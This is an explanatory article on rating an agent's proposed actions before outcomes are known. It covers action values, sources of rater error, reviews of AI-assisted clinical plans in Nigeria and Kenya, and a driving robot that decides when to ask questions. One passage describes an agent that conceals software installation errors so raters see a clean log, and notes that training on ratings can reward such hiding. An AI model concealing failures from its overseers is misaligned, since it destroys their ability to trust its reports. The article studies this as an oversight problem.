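# Judging an Agent's Proposed Action Without Seeing What Happens Next

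## What a rater sees and what the rating has to predict

A snapshot judgment is a rating of an action by a person or AI model (the rater) that has seen only the situation and the proposed action. Reviewers of medical records make these judgments, as do people who help train robots and chatbots. Recently, AI models have also begun rating the actions of other AI models this way. Whether an action is good or bad depends mostly on what happens afterward, so the rating is a forecast, even if the rater doesn't think of it as one.

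In two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments on it from a large language model (LLM), and then revised it. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had academic physicians compare the plans on paper, and these reviewers preferred the revised ones. Physicians at the clinics, who had examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement. Someone reading a clinic note can check whether the diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms and whether the drug fits the diagnosis, but the note won't include a symptom that the health worker never asked about.

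A second case comes from a driving simulator. A robot car is stuck behind a slower one, below its target speed, and can't move further left. At moments like this, the system in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) asks a person whether the car should slow down or move right and overtake. The person can see the road as it is now, but has to guess where the other cars will be in ten seconds and how well the robot will drive after changing lanes.

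A shopper who rates a chatbot before seeing the product is in much the same position. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave participants a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and let them question a chatbot about the items in an online store. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the chatbot. The buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The average rating for a chatbot trained to get good first ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65 on a five-point scale.

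### What an action is worth

The terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, fit all three cases. The state is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next. An observation is the part of the state that somebody sees, such as the temperature in the patient's note, whereas the infection itself is part of the state. An action is what the agent does (prescribe, overtake, recommend a television), and the reward is a number for how desirable the immediate result is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy as the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state.

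With these words it is possible to write down what an action is truly worth. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the standard form:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a the action, r the reward for this step and s′ the state that comes next. V(s′) is the total reward to expect from there onward, and E means an average over everything that could happen, weighted by its probability. Q(s, a) is the action value, or Q-value. (Many papers count later rewards for a little less than earlier ones. Nothing below turns on it.)

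The judgment depends mostly on the V term. Knox and colleagues show a car speeding toward a brick wall. The car has lost no reward yet, so r looks fine, but V(s′) is very low.

V also depends on the follow-up policy, which is how the agent, or the person advised, will actually behave after the rated action. The care plans in Kano included prescriptions that applied only if a laboratory test came back positive. The same written plan is worth a good deal if somebody runs the test and reads the result properly, and little otherwise.

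Regret is how much lower an action's value is than that of the best action available in the same state. It compares expectations and ignores luck, so buying a lottery ticket that is a bad bet carries regret even when the ticket wins. (Knox and colleagues also use regret to model how people state preferences.)

Ratings matter more when they are used to train an agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score samples of an agent's behaviour, software fits a reward function to their answers, and further training shifts the agent's policy toward behaviour that function scores highly. A rater who consistently makes the same mistake therefore teaches it to the agent.

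### The rating as the same sum with guesses in it

The rater would like to report Q(s, a) and can't, because the rater doesn't have the ingredients. In place of the state s there is an observation o, from which the rater forms a belief b about what the state might be. In place of the true effects of actions, which can go by the letter P, there is the rater's own model of them, P̂. And in place of the actual follow-up policy π there is an assumed one, π̂. The snapshot rating is the old formula with these substitutes:

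rating(o, a) = E[ r + V̂(s′) ], with s from b, s′ from P̂, and V̂ computed from P̂ and π̂

The formula describes a rater who reasons perfectly from beliefs that may be mistaken. Real raters don't compute this sum in their heads, and they probably do worse. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, make the same caveat about their own model, in which the rater judges by the return expected under a belief about the hidden state. The other two substitutes also appear in published work. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model a rater who imagines a policy and a set of transition rules, which together generate the future the rater has in mind. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, focus on the imagined policy.

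Some invented numbers make this less abstract. A robot has to carry an open cup of coffee across a room. The short path earns 10 if the coffee arrives and −50 if it spills. The long path earns a certain 6. If p is the chance of a spill, the short path is worth

10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p

The true spill rate is 10%, so the short path is worth 4 and the robot should go the long way. Taking the short path has a regret of 2. A rater who assumes a spill rate of 2% values the short path at 8.8 and approves it.

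The verdict changes where 10 − 60p equals 6, which is at p = 1/15, or just under 7%. So the rater didn't need to know the rate precisely. A rater who guessed 40% would be much further off but would still send the robot the right way. Errors in ratings matter only when they change how the actions rank, so an error that raises every option by the same amount doesn't change the choice.

### How a rater arrives at 2%

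To see where the rating and the true value part, replace the rater's guesses with the facts one at a time. Write Q[b, P̂, π̂] for the rating and Q[s, P, π] for the true value. Then

Q[b, P̂, π̂] − Q[s, P, π] =
(Q[b, P̂, π̂] − Q[s, P̂, π̂])
\+ (Q[s, P̂, π̂] − Q[s, P, π̂])
\+ (Q[s, P, π̂] − Q[s, P, π])

The top bracket is what the rater loses by not knowing the state, the middle one comes from predicting effects wrongly, and the bottom one from assuming the wrong follow-up. They add up to the whole error because the intermediate terms cancel. They can also cancel each other, so that a rater who is wrong twice gives the right rating by accident. (Swapping in a different order can change how much of the error lands in each bracket, though never the total.)

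A rater may not see every fact that matters. The cup may be full to the brim, for example, but the rater's camera angle doesn't show it. Lang and colleagues use the example of an agent installing software for a user. When an installation fails, the system prints an error message, which the agent can send to a place where the computer discards it. If the rater sees a clean log, it could mean that nothing went wrong or that the error message was discarded. Raters can also misjudge an action they watch. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recounts a case in which people watching video of a simulated robot hand approved what looked like a grasp, but the hand was only in front of the ball.

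A rater can also see the situation correctly but mispredict an action's effects, for example by seeing that the cup is full but underestimating how much coffee will slosh. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot on a grid has to reach some treasure quickly. The rater knows where the robot is and has the right goal, but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The rater therefore favours a move to the left, which leads to a dead end.

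A rater may also understand coffee but picture a steadier robot than the real one. Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this kind of mistake about what the agent will do next with a road along a cliff. The short route is better if the car will drive perfectly from then on, but otherwise the longer inland route is better. They tested this with simulated raters in a small grid world with cliffs, varying how often the agent made a random move and, separately, how often the rater expected it to. For an agent that moved at random half the time, training on the preferences of a rater who expected perfection gave an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for a rater with the right expectation. The accurate belief gave the higher return in three of the four settings. The exception was the agent that moved at random 10% of the time, where the rater who expected perfection did better (3.11 against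 1.47).

People do seem to judge this way. The same team showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, then asked everyone to choose between clips of faster and more cautious driving. Those who had seen the crash leaned more toward caution. The effect was small, with 46 people in each group, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. All participants chose between the same clips, but the two groups imagined different drivers at the wheel afterwards.

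The boundary between effects and follow-up depends on where the action ends. A spill on the short path is an effect if the action is taking the whole path, but it belongs to the follow-up if the action is only the first step and the spill happens three steps later. This matters because raters often judge small steps that are worth taking only because of later ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, asked an AI model called JEV whether each action in a text-based household game had helped toward the goal. In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but it put the mug away cold before going back to heat it. The table gives JEV's scores, from 0 to 1, as Liu and colleagues showed it more of the run.

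| What JEV saw | Putting the cold mug in the cabinet | Opening the microwave |
|---|---|---|
| History up to the action | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| History and the immediate result | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| The whole run | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Opening a microwave achieves nothing unless the agent then heats the mug, and JEV, using only the history, gave it almost no credit. In the middle row, one step of consequence information (anything that tells the rater what an action leads to) made the scores worse, because a mug in the cabinet looks like progress until the next few steps show otherwise. A score of 0.60 is still too high for a move the agent had to undo.

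Finally, the robot may have told the rater that spills are rare. The rated agent's influence doesn't need its own bracket in the sum above, because it acts through the other brackets, by changing what the rater believes about the state, the effects or the follow-up. Liang and colleagues base their account of the shopper on this influence. They separate a foresight value, which depends on beliefs the conversation has shaped, from a hindsight value, which need not depend on them.

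It still deserves separate treatment because the error tends to push ratings up. An honest mistake about coffee may raise or lower a rating, but an agent whose training rewards high ratings will tend to drift toward whatever raises them, including making the rater too hopeful. This can happen without anyone designing it or the agent intending it. In the software example, if raters read a clean log optimistically, hiding errors earns better ratings than leaving them in view, so training reinforces hiding them.

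### Disagreement about values

The reward r has stayed the same so far. The rater and the people the robot serves agreed about how bad a spill is and disagreed only about facts. A rater can also reach a verdict that is wrong from someone else's point of view because the two want different things.

A rater with a mistaken belief and a rater with different preferences can give the same rating. Suppose another rater knows that the spill rate is 10% but cares little about the carpet, counting a spill as −2 instead of −50. This rater values the short path at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8, the same as the misinformed rater. We can distinguish them by telling both the true spill rate. The misinformed rater's value then drops to 4 and their verdict changes, while the other rater's value and verdict stay the same.

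Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate this with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. Maybe she likes vegetables better, or maybe she dislikes them but believes they are good for her health. A helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

The driving question has this ambiguity too. Myers and colleagues ask it to learn the person's values, in this case how aggressively they want the car to drive. They assume that the person answers by comparing the true action values under the best possible follow-up, with some random noise. If a cautious person misjudges the gap in the right-hand lane and says "overtake", the system will infer that this person likes overtaking.

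Information about consequences can correct a rater's mistaken forecast, but it won't necessarily change what the rater wants. A system that treats every surprising rating as a factual error would therefore misclassify surprising ratings that come from the rater's preferences.

### Why one look at the outcome may not help

Watching the robot try the short path once would not reliably correct a bad forecast. With a 10% spill rate, a single run has a 90% chance of succeeding. When it succeeds, the rater sees 10 points on the short path against 6 on the long one and wrongly concludes that the short path is better. This would be outcome bias, which means judging a choice by how it turned out when the result is weak evidence of what the decider could have known.

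More runs help, but slowly. Ten runs in a row pass without a spill about one time in three. The payoff of a run on the short path has a standard deviation of 18 points, while the average payoffs of the two paths differ by only 2 points, so it takes 324 runs to separate them by two standard errors.

If somebody has already measured the spill rate, the rater can use it to settle the matter instead of doing hundreds of runs. Even a rough figure is enough if it falls on the correct side of 1 in 15. But the rate has to come from situations like the present one. A rate measured with half-full cups would not help much in predicting spills from a cup filled to the brim, and using it would reintroduce the hidden-facts error.

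### Why anyone judges this way

People still rely on snapshot judgments, often because there is no time for anything else. A driver choosing between braking and overtaking must answer while both are still possible. Myers and colleagues list this need for an immediate answer as a limitation of their method, and they expect it to cause problems in city traffic.

Cost is another reason to rely on written notes. To get a better standard than the notes, Abaluck and colleagues had a physician examine the patient again at each of 660 visits, and offered extra laboratory tests for three common conditions. A study can do that for a few months, but a clinic checking its everyday work will mostly read notes.

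Many outcomes also come late. A shopper finds out what a television is like after paying for it, and a treatment may take weeks to work or fail. A rater who waits for the result can no longer change the action, which is a serious loss if the action is hard to undo. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, trained a model that labels a software agent's proposed next step as critical, exploratory or noisy before the step runs, and replaces it if it is noisy. Liu and colleagues get their best results by showing the judge the whole run, but they note that a judge used to filter actions as they come up can see only the history.

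Sometimes there will never be an outcome to compare with the rating. In Kano, for ethical reasons, the clinic physicians treated the patients according to their own plans instead of the health workers', so there is no record of how a patient would have fared under the plan the reviewers were rating. The same is true of every action that a rater rejects.

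## Reviewing clinical decisions from the written record

Clinics mostly check their own care by record review, in which a physician who never met the patient reads the notes and judges whether the diagnosis and treatment were right. The notes usually list what the patient reported, then what the clinician measured or found on examination, then the diagnosis, and finally the plan. This order makes it easy to notice an antibiotic prescribed for a viral cold or a diagnosis of malaria in a patient with no fever.

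In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021) studied missed diagnostic opportunities in 21 English general practices. In each practice, two general practitioners (GPs) separately read the records for 100 randomly chosen consultations. If a GP found a new diagnosis, they read the patient's file from at least three months before the consultation to at least nine months after it, looking for signs of trouble such as repeat visits and hospital admissions. They then rated the diagnosis on a six-step scale from accurate to a certain missed opportunity. Each pair discussed every consultation that either GP had flagged. The pairs agreed that a missed opportunity was at least possible in 89 of 2,057 consultations, or 4.3%.

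Those GPs could see what became of the patient. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (2016) tested an American checklist for the same job, and its reviewer could also see what happened later, reading records from up to a year after the visit. The physicians who rated AI-assisted care in Kano and Nairobi had little or no information from after the visit, so they judged the care almost entirely on the record of the visit itself.

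### How a tidy note can be wrong

When a symptom is missing from the record because nobody asked about it, a reviewer can't see that it conflicts with the plan. For example, if a health worker doesn't ask a feverish patient about pain when urinating, a plan to test for malaria is consistent with the resulting note.

Notes can also contain things that didn't happen. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, sent observers with audio recorders into 180 emergency visits handled by nine trainee physicians at two American hospitals. The physicians thought the observers were there to time their work. A typical note listed questions about 14 body systems, while a typical audio recording contained questions about five. Overall, the recordings supported 38.5% of the systems that physicians had documented asking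 about. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the documented physical examinations they could have seen.

Much of the excess came from a stock phrase declaring all other systems normal. American billing rules had tied payment to documentation, and record software fills in a lot of text automatically. The excess was mostly in parts of the note that a reviewer would have little reason to check. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, only 3 of 55 documented abdominal or genital examinations lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations.

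Clinicians also leave things they did out of their notes. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009), a systematic review, includes a comparison of records with audio recordings of the same visits. The records mentioned blood pressure measurement in 83% of the visits where it took place, but advice to stop smoking in only 31% of the visits where it was given. So a reviewer who marks down every gap in a note will often penalise clinicians for failing to record something they did.

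Even a reviewer who knows a diagnosis was missed may be unable to work out why. In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* (2025), reviewers could find no contributing cause in 34% of the records.

### The same plans judged from paper and from the bedside

In Kano, Abaluck and colleagues could compare the judgments of physicians who had examined the patient with those of physicians who had only the written record, and with laboratory results. The physicians were judging plans by health workers who hold a three-year diploma and may be the main provider a patient sees in understaffed public clinics. Of the 660 pairs of plans the health workers wrote before and after reading the model's comments, 33% differed in the tests ordered, 41% in the diagnoses and 54% in the prescriptions. For 95% of patients, the health workers reported that the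 model's help had led to better care.

The on-site physician rated the health worker's two plans after treating the patient, usually that evening or the next day, using every available test result. The plans appeared as A and B in random order, and the physician couldn't see B until they had rated A. Because of a software fault, physicians in the first weeks always saw the unassisted plan first. The comparison therefore uses only the 491 visits after the repair, 450 of which have complete ratings.

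The academic physicians had more information than a typical record reviewer. Three of them, from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano, shared the work, and two rated each case. They read both of the health worker's plans, again without knowing which was which, along with the on-site physician's own note and all the test results. They did not know what the on-site physician had noticed but not written down. They rated only 59 cases. Abaluck and colleagues chose these because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

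The on-site physicians judged that 43% of the unassisted plans omitted a diagnosis that needed treatment, 38% omitted a medicine and 41% omitted some instruction for the patient. The model's feedback reduced missing medicines by 2.5 percentage points and missing instructions by 2.2 points. It had no measurable effect on missing or wrong diagnoses, or on wrong medicines, and it raised the number of useless tests from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

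The table gives the overall verdicts. Each cell has the percentage for unassisted plans, then the change after feedback in percentage points.

| Verdict on the plan | On-site physicians, 450 patients | On-site physicians, the 59 selected patients | Academic physicians, the same 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 64.2, −0.9 | 93.2, −3.6 | 63.4, −15.8 |
| Could cause short-term harm | 52.4, −1.8 | 90.5, −5.0 | 50.0, −12.5 |
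| Could cause long-term harm | 8.6, −0.9 | 47.1, −6.5 | 20.1, −8.4 |
| Less harmful than the other version | 26.3, +2.8 | 40.7, −7.1 | 12.6, +25.4 |
| Loses less healthy life than the other version | 14.0, +3.6 | 34.1, −0.5 | 29.2, +13.5 |

All the changes in the academics' column, and only those, are statistically significant. The nearest thing to a benefit in the on-site ratings was a borderline-significant drop of about one point in plans that would cause the patient a severe loss of healthy life. For the same 59 patients, the academics thought the revised plan less harmful in 38% of ratings and the original less harmful in 13%, while the on-site physicians judged the original less harmful slightly more often than the revised plan.

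The sample was small, at 59 patients. If we treat the two groups' ratings as independent, the gap between them on errors (16 points against 4) is a little under two standard errors, so it could be chance. The gap on which plan was less harmful is about 2.4 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. Because these were unusual patients, we don't know whether the academics would have preferred the revised plans for ordinary ones.

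When Abaluck and colleagues read the cases, most of the disagreement seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. Their instructions told the model to treat this as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart trouble, but the model often raised it anyway. In their sample response, the first item of advice for a patient with a leg joint problem is to recheck a blood pressure of 163/107. The academics thought this kind of extra care would help patients a lot, while the on-site physicians thought it would help less.

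The on-site physicians had met the patient, so they may have known that a particular patient wouldn't keep taking tablets for years, or had come about the leg and wanted the leg fixed. But the academics had more training and may have known more about the long-term risks of high blood pressure. They also had the test results and the other physician's findings, so missing facts about the patient's condition probably explain less of the gap than you'd expect when one group sees the patient and the other only reads the record. The disagreement looks more like two different forecasts of what treating blood pressure would achieve, and the study didn't follow any patient long enough to tell which was better.

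### How much of the error is missing facts

In one test, Abaluck and colleagues kept each health worker's diagnosis and plan but replaced the health worker's account of the patient with the on-site physician's, then asked the model for feedback again. Of the three parts of a rating error described earlier, this improves the belief about the patient's state without changing the model's understanding of medicine.

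The model's advice on laboratory tests improved when it had the physician's observations instead of the health worker's. With the health worker's observations, more of its test suggestions led away from the physician's plan than toward it (0.49 per patient against 0.37), while with the physician's observations, more led toward the plan than away (0.47 against 0.42). Its advice on prescriptions hardly changed. Across all kinds of advice, it still made about 1.25 suggestions per patient that would have taken the plan further from the physician's, compared with 1.32 when it had the health worker's observations.

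So missing facts account for a fairly small part of the trouble, at least on this measure. The measure is imperfect because it assumes that the physician's plan was right, and physicians leave things out of their notes too.

The health workers did little to filter the model's advice. They followed about a third of its suggestions. Of those, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all the model's suggestions.

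Abaluck and colleagues used laboratory tests to check plans without relying on anyone's opinion of them. They offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, and counted an ordered test as negative if the result was normal or the patient had no such symptoms. After feedback, the share of patients with a negative malaria test in their plan fell from 52% to 48%, but the share rose from 7% to 11% for urinary infection and from 8% to 13% for anemia. The model did not help health workers find more sick patients. One of the 27 extra anemia tests and one of the 15 extra urine tests came back positive.

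The model's one lost case of malaria was an accident. It had advised a health worker to confirm that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

Treatment for the three conditions was wrong in 7.4% of cases before feedback, and the 0.4-point change afterward was too small to distinguish from zero.

### One tool in Kenya, three kinds of evidence

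The Kano study has no data on patient outcomes under either plan. Outcome data are available from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi that built a similar tool, AI Consult, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and are not physicians. The current version of the tool reads the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge.

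Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians from several countries rated a random sample of 5,666. They saw the history, the vital signs, any test results, the diagnosis and the treatment plan, and they didn't know which clinicians had the tool or even that there was a tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In absolute terms, that is one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits. (OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.)

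These are large effects, and blinding rules out the simplest kind of favouritism, but reviewers may still have preferred fuller notes. The biggest drop, 32%, was in history-taking errors, which a reviewer can judge only from what the clinician wrote down. By the end of the study, notes were typically about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The tool warned clinicians about missing details, so they may well have asked more questions, but the ratings don't show whether they did or just wrote more down.

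Ratings of the records by two AI models showed larger reductions in treatment errors (22% and 19%) than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians had been revising their notes in response to one language model, and other language models then graded those notes.

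Patients' reports showed no clear difference between the groups. When Penda's staff phoned eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily produce that gap, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked trained physicians to read 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to get advice. The reviewers found that 99% of the model's responses were in line with local guidelines, but that 115 responses (7.8%) contained harmful recommendations. Only 14 responses had failed the guideline question, so at least 101 of the harmful ones had passed it. Advice can therefore follow the guideline for the condition in the note and still be bad for the patient, or at least seem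 so to the same reviewer.

Clinicians included all or part of the harmful advice in their final notes in 67 of the 115 cases. In 118 other records, the tool's advice wholly or partly removed a risk in the clinician's first draft. Follow-up found no patient injured by the harmful advice, but a low rate of injury could easily be missed in only 67 cases.

The 7.8% figure is itself a debatable forecast of harm. One reviewer supplied 10 of the 37 cases rated as major concerns, and a later audit found that many of the 37 were judgment calls. The count could also be too low. The reviewers read the same entries as the model, so if a clinician failed to record that a patient was pregnant, neither the model nor the reviewers would flag a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy.

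*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the newer version, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Callers who didn't know the assignments phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Two physicians, also unaware of the assignments, then decided whether each reported problem counted as a treatment failure, such as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis.

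In a review of 2,000 records, treatment plans were again rated higher with the tool, with 1.71 times the odds of a better rating (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw percentages lean against the tool and the adjusted figure leans in its favour, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic.

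The trial's ratings may not have measured what matters to patients. Some details of the trial fit this reading. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions straight into the record, which would improve the written plan even if the patient went home with the same pills. The researchers also found no difference between the groups in particular decisions, such as whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure.

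The other reading is that the trial was too small. Its designers planned for a tool that would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was too much to expect from a 13% reduction in treatment errors. If failures fell in proportion to those errors, the odds ratio would be about 0.87, well inside the interval. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating a condition such as high blood pressure.

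Both readings can be true. The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one, so the better ratings are weak evidence that patients benefited, and the unchanged outcomes weak evidence against it.

Experts reviewed 1,000 cases from the trial in which the tool had shown a red warning signal, and rated 92% of its advice as safe and appropriate. Clinicians had fully followed the advice in fewer than 20% of cases, and the experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The clinicians may have been ignoring good advice, but some may also have seen something in the patient that made the advice wrong and not written it down. An expert who has only the record can't tell which happened.

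### Whether more reviewers would help

Physicians who read the same file often disagree. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) gave 30 physicians the same 319 reports of patients who had done badly after leaving hospital, and asked whether medical care had caused the problem. Unlike someone making a snapshot judgment, the reviewers knew how each case had ended. Individual physicians blamed care in 7% to 68% of cases. All 30 agreed in seven cases, and in each of those they judged that care was not to blame.

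Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The median kappa for pairs of Forster's physicians was 0.26. The panel that rated the Nairobi visits had training and worked examples for every point on the scale, but its kappa was only 0.22 to 0.29 on whether a visit contained an error. The English GPs reached a much higher kappa, 0.63, but largely because they agreed about visits where nothing was wrong. Of the 207 consultations that at least one GP flagged as a possible missed diagnosis, both had flagged only 35 before they talked.

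Forster and colleagues estimated how many reviewers it would take to be sure. No one knew the true answers, so they inferred them from the pattern of agreement, using a statistical model. It put the share of true cases at 47.6%, and an average reviewer caught 64% of these and wrongly flagged 17% of the rest. If three reviewers all say that care was to blame, the probability that they are right is

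0.476 × 0.64³ / (0.476 × 0.64³ + 0.524 × 0.17³) ≈ 0.98

With two reviewers it is about 0.93, so they concluded that 95% certainty takes three who agree.

Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. That's reasonable if one is strict, another is lenient and a third is tired. It fails when the file is misleading, because everyone who reads it is wrong for the same reason. Physicians who read a note that omits a patient's painful urination will agree with each other, and using thirty of them instead of three won't correct the error.

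Disagreement among reviewers is also less worrying than a bias they share when comparing two groups of plans. If the reviewers don't know which plans had AI help, their individual quirks add noise to both groups and make a real difference harder to see. A shared preference for thorough notes would favour whichever group had more thorough notes. Replacing the physicians with AI raters wouldn't fix this. In Nairobi, the AI models agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other, so they could review written records more cheaply, but they would still be judging the plans without seeing the patient.

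### Inexpensive facts that the notes left out

Examining patients a second time revealed the most problems. In Kano, on-site physicians saw patients whom a health worker had just seen, and judged that about four in ten plans lacked a diagnosis, a medicine or an instruction. This is also the most expensive of these checks because a physician has to see every patient.

Neither the model's feedback nor an examination by a physician would have led to tests for most of the patients with anemia or urinary infections. Of 49 patients whose blood tests pointed to anemia, the health workers had planned to test four and would have tested five after the model's feedback. The on-site physicians, who had examined these patients themselves, also ordered the test for only four. A test costing about 50 cents, offered to every adult with symptoms on a checklist, found the other 45. Of 15 patients with a positive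 test for urinary infection, the health workers would have tested two, or three after feedback, and the physicians tested three.

Reviewing the malaria tests would have required even less information. The health workers wanted to test more than half of all patients, but only 15 of 575 had malaria, because the study took place in the dry season. A reviewer who knew that figure could have questioned most of the tests without examining or testing anyone.

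Checking whether a note faithfully records a visit requires someone in the room. Berdahl and colleagues used observers and recorders. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) instead sent trained actors posing as ordinary patients to primary care practices in New Jersey. Because each actor's illness was scripted, the researchers knew beforehand what a good clinician should discover and could compare it with the record.

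Phoning patients is also cheap, and it shows what happened after the visit. Only 90 patients in the Kenya trial were lost to follow-up. But patients can be content with bad treatment. In the earlier Nairobi study, 7.9% of patients whom reviewers thought had received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think that seeking care elsewhere partly reflects whether patients felt they got the medicine they wanted.

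## Comparing a robot's possible next actions

Someone watching a simulated highway can see every car on it, whereas a clinic note can omit facts that matter, so the highway viewer mainly has to predict what happens next. Robotics researchers have long asked people for judgments like this. In two early methods, TAMER (2008) and COACH (2015), a human trainer scored or corrected an agent's individual actions. Myers and colleagues wanted to ask less of the person and have the robot use each answer immediately, without a separate training phase. Their robot asks which of two possible next actions is better, but only when it estimates that the answer is worth the interruption.

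### How the robot decides when to ask

Before it interacts with anyone, the robot trains on many versions of the task. In the driving simulator, each version represents a driver with particular preferences for lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. Training gives the robot an estimate of the action value Q(s, a; ω) for each version ω and each of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

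With a new person, the robot doesn't know which ω applies. Unless it has better information, it starts by treating every version it trained on as equally likely. It then takes the action with the highest average value under that belief.

If it asks about actions a₁ and a₂, it assumes that a person with tastes ω will choose a₁ with probability

H(a₁ | ω) = 1 / (1 + exp(β[Q(s, a₂; ω) − Q(s, a₁; ω)]))

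This is a logistic function. It equals 50% when the two actions are equally good and approaches 100% as a₁ pulls ahead. The constant β sets how quickly that happens, and Myers and colleagues used 10. The robot then updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in ω ∝ old belief in ω × H(answer | ω)

To decide whether to ask at all, the robot works out the expected value of information (EVOI), which is how much better it expects its next choice to be if it hears the answer first:

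EVOI(a₁, a₂) = P(a₁) max E[Q | a₁] + P(a₂) max E[Q | a₂] − max E[Q]

P(a₁) is the robot's probability that the person will choose a₁. E[Q | a₁] is an action's average value under the belief the robot would hold after that answer, and "max" picks the action with the highest average. The robot asks the question with the highest EVOI if that EVOI exceeds a threshold c, which was 0.05 in the driving experiments, and otherwise drives on without asking.

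(Myers and colleagues print the formula with the maximum inside the average over ω. Read literally, that makes every question worth exactly zero. The version above follows their description in words.)

In an example with invented values, a robot chooses between slowing down and overtaking. The person is equally likely to be an aggressive driver, who values overtaking at 1 and slowing down at 0.6, or a cautious one, who values overtaking at 0.2 and slowing down at 0.8. Without asking, the robot slows down, which averages 0.7 against 0.6 for overtaking. If it asks first, it can expect about 0.9. Asking raises the expected value by about 0.2, so the robot asks.

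### The driving study

Myers and colleagues tested this with 22 people through a web page. Each person stated a favourite lane, a preferred speed and which of the two mattered more. They then answered the car's questions over five drives with each of three methods, in random order and without knowing which was which. With one rival method, the car asked at random moments. With the other, it asked whenever it was very unsure how much its best action was worth.

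| How the robot chose its questions | Questions | Gap from preferred speed | Time in preferred lane | Repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of information | 8.24 | 7.9% | 56% | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 10.33 | 14.7% | 51% | 8.51 |
| Random moments | 8.81 | 11.3% | 47% | 1.03 |

The differences in lane-keeping are within the noise, but the speed result is more convincing. Each of those columns includes only the people who said they cared more about that preference, so each group had fewer than 22 people.

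Most of the uncertainty method's questions repeated the one it had just asked. A robot can be very unsure how well a drive will go even when no answer would change what it does next, and EVOI gives such questions no value. On a seven-point scale, people rated the EVOI method 5.32 for asking at important moments, compared with 4.00 for the uncertainty method and 4.23 for the random method.

All of this measures whether the car drove the way people said they wanted. The study didn't test whether people who chose "overtake" had correctly predicted what would happen next.

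### What the answer model takes for granted

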